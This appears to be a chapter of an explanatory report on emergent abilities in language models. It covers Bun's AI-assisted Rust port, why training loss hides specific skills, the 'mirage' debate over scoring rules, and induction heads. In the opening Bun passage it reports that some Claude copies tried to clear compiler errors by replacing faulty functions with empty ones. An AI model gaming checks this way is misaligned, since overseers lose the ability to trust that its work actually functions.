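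Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel through 1,448 files. One copy translated each file, two others checked the translation for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this first pass took about two days. None of the resulting code worked. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some copies of Claude tried to eliminate them by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The models then worked through the errors and failing tests until Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms.

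A Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), gives Sumner's estimates that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three developers about a year by hand. It also reports 19 known regressions, all of which the team says it has fixed, and that about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks.

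Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* on 27 July that Bun's Rust version still had no stable release, and that the project's bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on 9 July. The warning about upkeep is fair, but people were already relying on the new code, since Willison (2026) had found a week earlier that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running on it.

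A port is a favourable task for a model because the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do and the tests can check it. The port shows how much models have improved at coding since GPT-3's toy bank account, but it gives little evidence of what they can learn from web text alone, because developers now also train them deliberately and extensively on code.

### Would looking at the data have helped?

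A search of GPT-3's training text would have found Python. GPT-2 had already learned some French by accident, so it would have been reasonable to guess that GPT-3 would learn something about code. Amodei's estimate of how much of the text was Python could have supported that guess, but he cites it to help explain a result that had already surprised him.

Nobody could have forecast how well GPT-3 would program. The smaller GPT-3 models learned from the same mix of text, and the one with 12 billion parameters solved no HumanEval problems, so nobody could have worked out from the data alone how large a model had to be. The transfer formula does include size, but it was published in 2021, after GPT-3, and predicts loss rather than programming ability. Chen and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues knew exactly what was in their data, and both still guessed wrong about its effects.

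People also have to decide which skills to look for. Web text contains traces of a great many skills, and the finished model never becomes good at most of them. Raffel's team noticed the code but saw no use for it.

A list of what the training data contained would still have helped researchers decide what to test. Counting the programming languages in the scrape would very likely have shown JavaScript near the top, and someone at OpenAI could then have asked GPT-3 to write a web page before a customer did.

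## Why training loss gave no warning of specific skills

OpenAI could predict GPT-3's loss but did not expect the model to write Python. The loss is an average over all the training text, and very little of that text was code, so OpenAI could predict it without knowing how well the model would write code.

Suppose code makes up 0.5% of the tokens. As the model improves, its loss on code falls from 2.0 to 1.0, while its loss on everything else stays the same. The average loss then falls by

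0.005 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.005

If code is a small share of the training data, a model's perplexity on code could drop from 7.4 to 2.7, a large improvement, while its average training loss might fall only from 2.000 to 1.995. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, making the model about 3% larger would lower the average by the same amount, so an engineer watching the loss curve would have no reason to investigate.

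The 0.5% figure is invented but realistic. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of Google models trained on 2.81 trillion tokens. Of those tokens, 18.7 billion, or about 0.7%, came from web pages containing code, and that count includes the English on those pages.

Engineers can measure the loss on code separately, as Hernandez and colleagues did for Python, but they first have to suspect that code is worth measuring. Many skills are also much narrower than a programming language.

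### Same loss, different skills

Two models can have the same average loss but very different skills. If code makes up 0.5% of the text, a model with a loss of 2.0 on everything has about the same average loss as a model with a loss of 1.0 on code and 2.005 on the rest.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) took a model trained mostly on English and trained it further on other languages, including Basque. They trained one version on only the new language and another on a mixture that was 20% English. The two versions reached almost the same perplexity on unseen text in the new language. But according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the version that kept some English scored up to seven points higher on multiple-choice tests. Its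 score in Basque jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply. The version trained without English had quickly lost much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and its perplexity did not show this loss.

Loss can still be a useful guide to skills when the training data stays much the same, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues. Berti and colleagues describe its main experiment, which tested three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on twelve tasks throughout training. On four of the tasks, scores stayed near random guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. Models of different sizes with the same loss got similar scores.

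Anyone who knew in advance the loss at which a skill appears could have used training loss as a warning. But the researchers found that threshold by watching models cross it, so the method is better at predicting a skill in later models than in the first model to show it.

### Smooth on average, abrupt in places

In a 2022 paper, Ganguli and colleagues focus on the contrast between a model's overall loss and its performance on specific tasks. Larger models reliably have lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with better overall results across many tasks. But performance on a single task can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. They argue that this is possible because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. They compare this to the weather, which is harder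 to predict for a particular day than for a season.

This explains how an average can hide a sudden change, but not why the change should be sudden, since performance on a tiny slice of the data could just as well improve gradually. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when or why abrupt gains happen, but they cite three published sets of results as evidence that such gains do happen.

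The best-known example of a sudden gain is GPT-3's three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the problems right. The model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%.

Another example comes from Gopher, a language model built by the AI company DeepMind and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

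The last example is Google's work on program synthesis, from the paper by Austin and colleagues. The share of the model's programs that were correct barely increased as the model grew by two orders of magnitude, then rose from 6% to 13% when it grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

The addition and MMLU curves have large gaps just where they rise. OpenAI tested no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion, a factor of almost 40. GPT-3's addition score could have risen by about 19 points with each doubling in size in that first gap, and the published results would be the same. That would still be a fast rise after a long stretch near zero, but a developer who increased model size in small steps would have some warning.

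Easier problems also hinted at later gains in arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter model could already do some two-digit additions, so anyone who tested it on both easier and harder problems would have had reason to expect larger models to do better.

### Two accounts of the same programs

The program-synthesis example is the most relevant here and also the most debatable. Ganguli and colleagues took it from a paper by Austin and colleagues, who say that performance grew log-linearly with model size, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. That sounds like a steady gain rather than an abrupt one.

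Austin and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 974 short Python problems that a beginner should be able to solve, such as removing the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. They evaluated the model on 500 of them. The model wrote 80 programs for each problem, and the researchers ran every program against three tests. They scored the model by the share of problems for which at least one program passed and by the share of all programs that passed.

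The share of problems solved rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60% for the largest model. The share of correct programs, which is the measure Ganguli and colleagues describe, was less predictable.

Suppose a test has ten problems, a model writes 80 programs for each, and a problem counts as solved if at least one program is correct. A small model solves four problems, with two correct programs for each. It has solved 40% of the problems, but only 8 of its 800 programs, or 1%, are correct. A larger model gets half its programs right on those same four problems, and two right on a fifth. The share of problems solved rises from 40% to 50%, while the share of correct programs rises from 1% to about 20%, almost entirely because the larger model is more reliable on the four problems that the small model could barely do. Something like this happened in the real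 test, where many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs.

The paper gives both scores at three model sizes for a group of 100 problems:

| Parameters | Problems solved by at least one program | Programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

The share of correct programs rose by less than 4 points while the model grew more than eightfold, then by almost 13 points when it doubled. The share of problems solved also sped up, rising 13 points over the first increase in size and 15 over the second, so it did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With only 100 problems, some of the difference could be chance. The straight line that Austin and colleagues report comes from the larger test.

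Adding solved examples to the prompt helped nearly as much as the doubling in size. The share of the largest model's programs that were correct rose from 10.2% with no examples to 16.8% with three.

Both accounts are fair, but they matter to different users. Someone who can test 80 programs automatically and keep one that works would have seen steady progress, while someone who asks for one program and runs it would have seen little improvement for a long time, then a sharp rise. The steady measure also gave more warning, because it picked up problems that the model solved only once or twice in 80 attempts.

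### What Wei and colleagues counted as emergent

Wei and colleagues gave these jumps their usual name, emergent abilities, which they define as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph of score against model size or training compute, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. Extending the curve from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the rise.

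*Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) lists two kinds of emergent ability. The first consists of tasks that a model can do from a short prompt, usually one with a few examples. The second consists of techniques that help large models but do nothing for small ones or make them worse. The best-known is chain-of-thought prompting, which leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and Tay report that it did not help smaller models with school maths problems, but that a large model using it solved 57% of them.

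Here are some of the abilities on the list, with the model in which each one first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling which meaning of a word a sentence uses | PaLM | 540 billion |
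| Using chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Using written working for eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. The thresholds range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, so there is no single size at which models become capable.

Most of this evidence comes from earlier papers. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers. Two of them judged each curve by eye, and they acknowledge that "near-random" is partly subjective. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent, and 45 as flat, with no model doing better than chance. The other 40 fit no group, often because the results were too noisy or had no clear relation to model size.

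Programming tasks fall into more than one group. Finding bugs and describing what a line of code does were emergent, appearing only with PaLM. Performance was flat on the tasks called "program synthesis" and "python programming challenge", although Google's 137-billion-parameter model had solved most of Austin's beginner problems in 2021 when given 80 attempts at each. Arithmetic tasks are also split, since simple arithmetic was smooth, a modified version was emergent and multistep arithmetic was flat. A label such as "emergent" therefore describes how particular models performed on a particular test, and we can infer little from it about coding or arithmetic as a whole.

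Flat performance curves also misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling which meaning of a word a sentence used, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later succeeded with much the same design, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

The scale at which a skill appears can also change. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the full GPT-3, almost three times its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got at least 98.5% of simple additions right. Accuracy can also vary with how much reasoning a model does. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which tested harder arithmetic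 and scored the first 15 significant digits, GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with the maximum.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the loss on a task could have given a warning. For six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers instead of the average loss on general text. This loss fell in small models even while their scores stayed near chance, so the models were making progress that the scores did not show. This is one reason some researchers attribute the jumps to the scoring rules. But the loss did not show how large a model would have to be before its score began to rise.

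### Putting a number on a jump

Judging curves by eye is slow and open to argument, so the BIG-bench team proposed two formulas. Take a series of models from smallest to largest, with scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to a larger model than the highest does. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

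Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the overall improvement by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Linearity calculates that size from the mean of the squared steps, and breakthroughness from the median. A sudden jump raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so it gives low linearity and high breakthroughness.

Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise in steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, for a total of 85. Breakthroughness is the total divided by the median step, or 85 / 10 = 8.5. Linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would have been 3.

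Breakthroughness depends heavily on which models are in the series. Adding two smaller models to this example, with scores of 3% and 4%, lowers the median step to 5 points and doubles breakthroughness to 17.4, although the jump from 20% to 90% is unchanged. If more than half the steps are zero, as can easily happen with a hard task and many small models, the formula divides by zero.

The measures don't always match human judgement. Berti and colleagues list a task about the periodic table among those with high breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues list it among those that improve smoothly.

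Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks of many sizes to count, using hundreds of random seeds and keeping the data and settings the same. Depending on the seed, performance either improved steadily or jumped as the networks grew. At some sizes, the networks split into those that had learned to count and those that had not, with few in between. In a similar experiment on addition, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model at each size, as is usual for expensive models, sees only one of the possible results at that size and could easily mistake a jump caused by chance for a threshold.

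### The complex-systems objection

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling these jumps emergence because the word has an older and stricter meaning in the study of complex systems. A property emerges, suddenly or gradually, when the parts of a system organize themselves so that people can predict the system's behaviour from a few large-scale quantities and ignore most of the detail. For instance, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking every molecule.

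They give five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more parts produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, and its new organization calls for a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many different things.
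- It can use what it learned on one task to do others.

A sharp rise in a test score does not establish any of these conditions. Even the condition about rapid change requires evidence that the network reorganized internally. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once it is complete. When a programmer adds the last missing loop, the program goes from not working at all to working fully in one step, but nobody would say that a new property had emerged.

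Krakauer and colleagues also think that claims of emergence need stronger evidence for language models than for physical systems. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so any complex pattern they form must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. They call a language model a "knowledge-in" system because training adjusts every parameter separately using a huge amount of human writing. If a model can add numbers or write Python, training may have put that ability there piece by piece.

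Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. This is one of the more promising cases they discuss, though it involves no sudden change as models get larger. They consider even this case uncertain, partly because a later study described the picture as a large collection of rules of thumb.

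Their objection is a sound warning against reading too much into a graph, because we can't tell from the addition curve alone whether GPT-3 had found a general method for adding or had accumulated many partial ones. But a developer with only the smaller GPT-3 models, which all scored under 1%, would have had just as much trouble foreseeing a score of 80%, whatever people called the change.

Under the stricter definition, researchers can test for emergence by looking for a suitable mechanism inside the network. Berti and colleagues adopt this as the best test and report that researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

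## How scoring rules can make gradual gains look sudden

Wei and colleagues had catalogued abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. The models had been improving all along, they argued, but the scoring gave no credit for an answer until it was perfect.

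### Thirty tokens that must all be right

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. A model with a loss of ℓ on a token gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), so p climbs smoothly towards 1. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long, and the test gives one mark for a perfect answer and nothing for any other. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of each other, then

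chance of a mark ≈ p^L

Here are some values for an answer of 30 tokens, about the length of a very short function:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

When p goes from 0.80 to 0.90, the model makes half as many mistakes, but its score rises by only 4 points. When p goes from 0.95 to 0.99, the score rises by more than 50 points. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress throughout.

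Small tests make the curve look even sharper. A model with p = 0.80 gets about one answer in 800 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it has an 88% chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do the task at all. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. If a developer trains one model with p = 0.80 and the next has p = 0.99, the graph jumps from about 0% to 74%.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though the answer is a single letter. Suppose a question has two options, and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Its mark goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. If many questions cross the halfway point at about the same model size, the score for the whole test jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory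 of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score with a cut-off can jump even when the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps.

The formula p^L is only a rough guide. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that its independence assumption is false, and questions also differ in difficulty. If a model has p = 1 on half the questions and p = 0.80 on the other half, its average p is 0.90, but it scores 50% rather than the 4% the formula gives for that average. The formula therefore explains the shape of a curve better than its height.

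### Arithmetic, BIG-bench and pictures

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic, using the four models in the GPT-3 family that they could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers marked whole answers right or wrong, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. They then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size.

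They also generated many more test problems. On the larger tests, even the smallest model got more whole answers right than expected by chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly in line with p^L.

This is good evidence that the small models had partly learned arithmetic. But the smooth curve is based on only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the graph could easily fail to show a sharp bend between those two.

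Their second test was a survey of BIG-bench, the source of many of the reported jumps. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules produced a jump, as measured by the breakthroughness formula. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under either exact string match, which requires every token to be right, or multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark only if the correct option has the highest probability. The 92% is weak evidence by itself, because if these two rules were very common, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause.

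"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gives more direct evidence from Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were public. LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the same answers with the Brier score. The paper also warns that some curves would look like jumps by chance because there are so many of them. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families makes up to 88,000 curves (the paper says about a million).

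In the last test, the researchers tried to create jumps themselves in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress photographs and redraw them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they made up a new scoring rule that counted only pictures redrawn with an error below a cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to redraw pictures suddenly. Networks that recognized handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get every character in a set right.

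The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they don't show whether any particular jump in a language model arose this way. The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage existed only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

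### Programs that pass or fail

Code is an extreme case, because researchers usually count a program as correct only if it passes every test, and one wrong token can break it. But the formula fits code less well than it fits addition, because a programming problem has many correct solutions and a sum has only one.

Researchers working on code had noticed the problem two years before the mirage paper. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced 10,000 programming problems, half of them for testing, and reported two scores. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. The test case average is the share of tests a program passes, averaged over the problems. The paper warns that strict accuracy may hide improvements in weak models, and suggests that later researchers could rely on it alone once models are good enough. Chen and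 colleagues used only strict accuracy when they tested Codex on these problems two months later.

A program that passes seven tests out of eight may be nearly right, but partial credit can also reward a program that does nothing useful. If the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and most of the test numbers are not, a program that always answers "no" will pass most of the tests. Allowing many attempts but still requiring a program to pass every test avoids this problem, and Austin and colleagues got their steadier curve this way.

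The same arithmetic applies to long programming jobs, with steps in place of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers how long a task a model can finish half the time. If every step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the task, the number of steps is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long. Someone who measures only single steps could think progress was stalling just as the model became much more useful.

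The same paper reports that, in practice, accuracy per step is not constant and models may correct their own mistakes. Self-correction matters a great deal in programming. Claude's first draft of Bun in Rust would have scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule, but the models could read the error messages and fix the code.

The argument about scoring does little to explain why GPT-3's ability to write code first surprised people in 2020. Brown and colleagues had published no programming scores for the smaller GPT-3 models, so nobody had a flat curve to misread.

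### Why the jumps can still matter

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 catalogue, answered the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another score, but argues that for many tasks people care about the all-or-nothing score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add, and any scheme for doing so is arbitrary. Token edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally close to 38.

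Wei also concedes that the curves might look smooth if researchers could test every size of model. But developers make each model several times larger than the last. The three PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A developer deciding whether to train the next model has results only from the few sizes that exist.

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agrees with the mathematics of the mirage paper but disagrees that it makes all emergent abilities a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a series to be right, so the sharp curve describes what users will experience on those tasks.

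Barak adds that people often can't break a task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. This objection is harder to answer, because without a list of parts researchers don't know which smoothly changing quantity to measure. They can count the correct digits in the answer to a sum, but nobody has a comparable list for designing a piece of software.

A smooth curve found afterwards is also not a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues made predictions and confirmed them, but only about how existing models' answers would look under a different score. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* mocked treating curves found afterwards as predictions. The commenter imagined a conversation in which a researcher admits to picking a smooth measure out of thousands after seeing that it worked, and can't name anyone who wrote down a prediction beforehand.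 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth substitute measure could predict an all-or-nothing score, but said that one that did would be very significant.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who include all three mirage paper authors, studied this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the models' scores on each question followed training compute. On one benchmark, ARC Challenge, they first scored models by the log of the probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written. The correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's probability as a share of the total for the options on offer, only 40% of the questions had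 a correlation that high. The proportion was no higher with the Brier score, and it was lower when answers were marked right or wrong.

At least on multiple-choice tests, switching to a gradual score is not enough to make results predictable, because results also depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, and fluctuations in these probabilities don't cancel out over many questions.

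### Tests where gradual scores stay flat too

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang found two tests where even a good gradual score showed no progress before the jump, which suggests that scoring rules do not cause all the jumps.

They reported a loss threshold of about 2.2 for four tests: MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of maths word problems). They also did 28 smaller training runs on up to 500 billion tokens each, and the resulting models stayed close to chance on all four tests.

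MMLU and C-Eval have four options per question. Du and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the correct option stayed at about 0.25 until the loss fell to the threshold, then began to rise. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect any ability. Summed over four options, the score averages 1.5 for a model that always puts all its probability on option A and 0.75 for one that gives every option 0.25, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The score is evidence of ability only when it is below 0.75, and their models reached that level only after the loss passed the threshold.

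Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with LaMDA. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks whose jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This part of their reply is less certain because they had to guess how Schaeffer's team scaled the scores.

Their main result is strong evidence against the idea that gradual scores remove every jump, but it is limited in scope. They did not try gradual scores on the maths problems. The 2.2 figure applies only to their models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. The threshold may also depend more on the test's format than on knowledge, since a model that has learned the material must still learn to reply with the right letter.

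### Newer tests of the dispute

To study the multiple-choice format, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available model with half a billion parameters, and replaced part of its upper layers with random numbers. They then retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times with different random numbers. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to give a valid option, and the other scored 25% or more.

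The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers, which is a gradual score, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against the copies forming a single group (p < 0.001). In some cases, separate groups were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. In the addition experiments, the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token and again found two groups.

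This partly supports both sides. An individual model really can go from lacking a skill to having it, while the proportion of models with the skill rises gradually with size. Zhao and colleagues worked with small networks and a partly rebuilt model, so it is unclear how much the largest models vary in this way.

Averaging over questions can also hide progress. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty. As models grow, results on easy and hard questions at first move in opposite directions and roughly cancel out, so the average stays flat. Once results on both start to improve, the average climbs steeply. Plotting the easy and hard questions separately would have shown changes while the overall score was still flat.

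*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a counterexample to the mirage claim. It describes a retrieval problem that transformers, the kind of network used in GPT-3, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Hard limits of this kind are therefore possible, although an artificial retrieval problem is very different from answering MMLU questions or writing Python.

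It is now settled that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual progress look sudden, and that they did so in some of the best-known examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. But not every jump is an artefact of scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches much the same conclusion, because researchers have also found sharp changes in gradual scores and inside networks during training. The review leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works internally.

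*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the scoring rule first when a new jump appears. The case for emergence is stronger if the jump also persists with different prompts and a different selection of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also begins to answer Wei's question about forecasting. It used the scores of small models given hints to forecast a much larger model's ordinary, all-or-nothing score on GSM8K to within three percentage points.

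## Why some skills are learned abruptly during training

In their graphs, Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also test checkpoints from a single model's training, and there too some skills appear within a short stretch after a long period without visible progress. They can then compare the network just before and just after the change to find which parts differ.

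### Induction heads

Transformers such as GPT-3 process text in layers, each containing several attention heads. At each point in the text, a head gives every token so far a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with large weights. These weights, which add up to 1, are the head's attention pattern. The patterns start out roughly uniform, and training shapes them.

Some heads become induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. One of their test passages is the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" takes up three tokens: "D", "urs" and "leys". Once the name has appeared, two heads working together can complete it the next time:

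- A head in one layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before.
- When the text reaches "urs" again, a head in a later layer gives a large weight to the position with the matching record, and "leys" becomes a likely next token.

Induction heads help a model predict any repeated sequence, including a variable name in a program, but they can also make its predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the passage, after two mentions of Mrs Dursley, a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less well than it did before it developed them.

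Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how well a model used the text it had already seen, they compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there, in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which comes only 1 or 2% of the way through the training of a large model. The change affected enough tokens to leave a visible bump in the training loss, whereas a skill such as arithmetic affects too few tokens to leave one.

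Olsson's team ran experiments to test whether induction heads caused the gain, since the timing alone doesn't prove it. Induction heads normally need two layers, and one-layer models never showed the sudden gain. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed it too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models the evidence was only a correlation, sometimes based on as few as 15 checkpoints. Those models might have learned to combine layers in general at that point, which would have produced induction heads along with other mechanisms that could explain the gain.

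*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal test to somewhat larger models. It reports that removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance on artificial token sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

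Few-shot prompts, like the ones Shameem used to generate web pages with GPT-3, also depend on learning from context. But Olsson and colleagues measured that ability more broadly, and a model that can copy a name from earlier in a passage may still be unable to follow worked examples of JSX.

### Grokking

In grokking, a related kind of delayed change, a network quickly memorizes its training examples but does badly on new ones. Much later, after many more passes through the same examples, its score on new examples suddenly rises because it has learned a general rule.

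*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes sudden gains without an initial stage of memorizing the training examples. Its networks saw each example once, and did badly on both old and new examples until they mastered the whole task. Before the jump, they gradually built useful internal features that did not yet improve their scores. Induction heads are closer to this pattern than to gains that follow memorizing, because the training loss drops when they form.

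### Ten copies of each model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills that appear suddenly do so at the same point in every training run. It used Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints per training run. The tests covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size that differed in their random seed.

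In one task, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply that token. For each run, Baherwani and colleagues found the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability, and counted the skill as learned from then on. At the smaller sizes, the model learned the task early in some runs, late in others and never in some. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned sooner on average. Results were similar on three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

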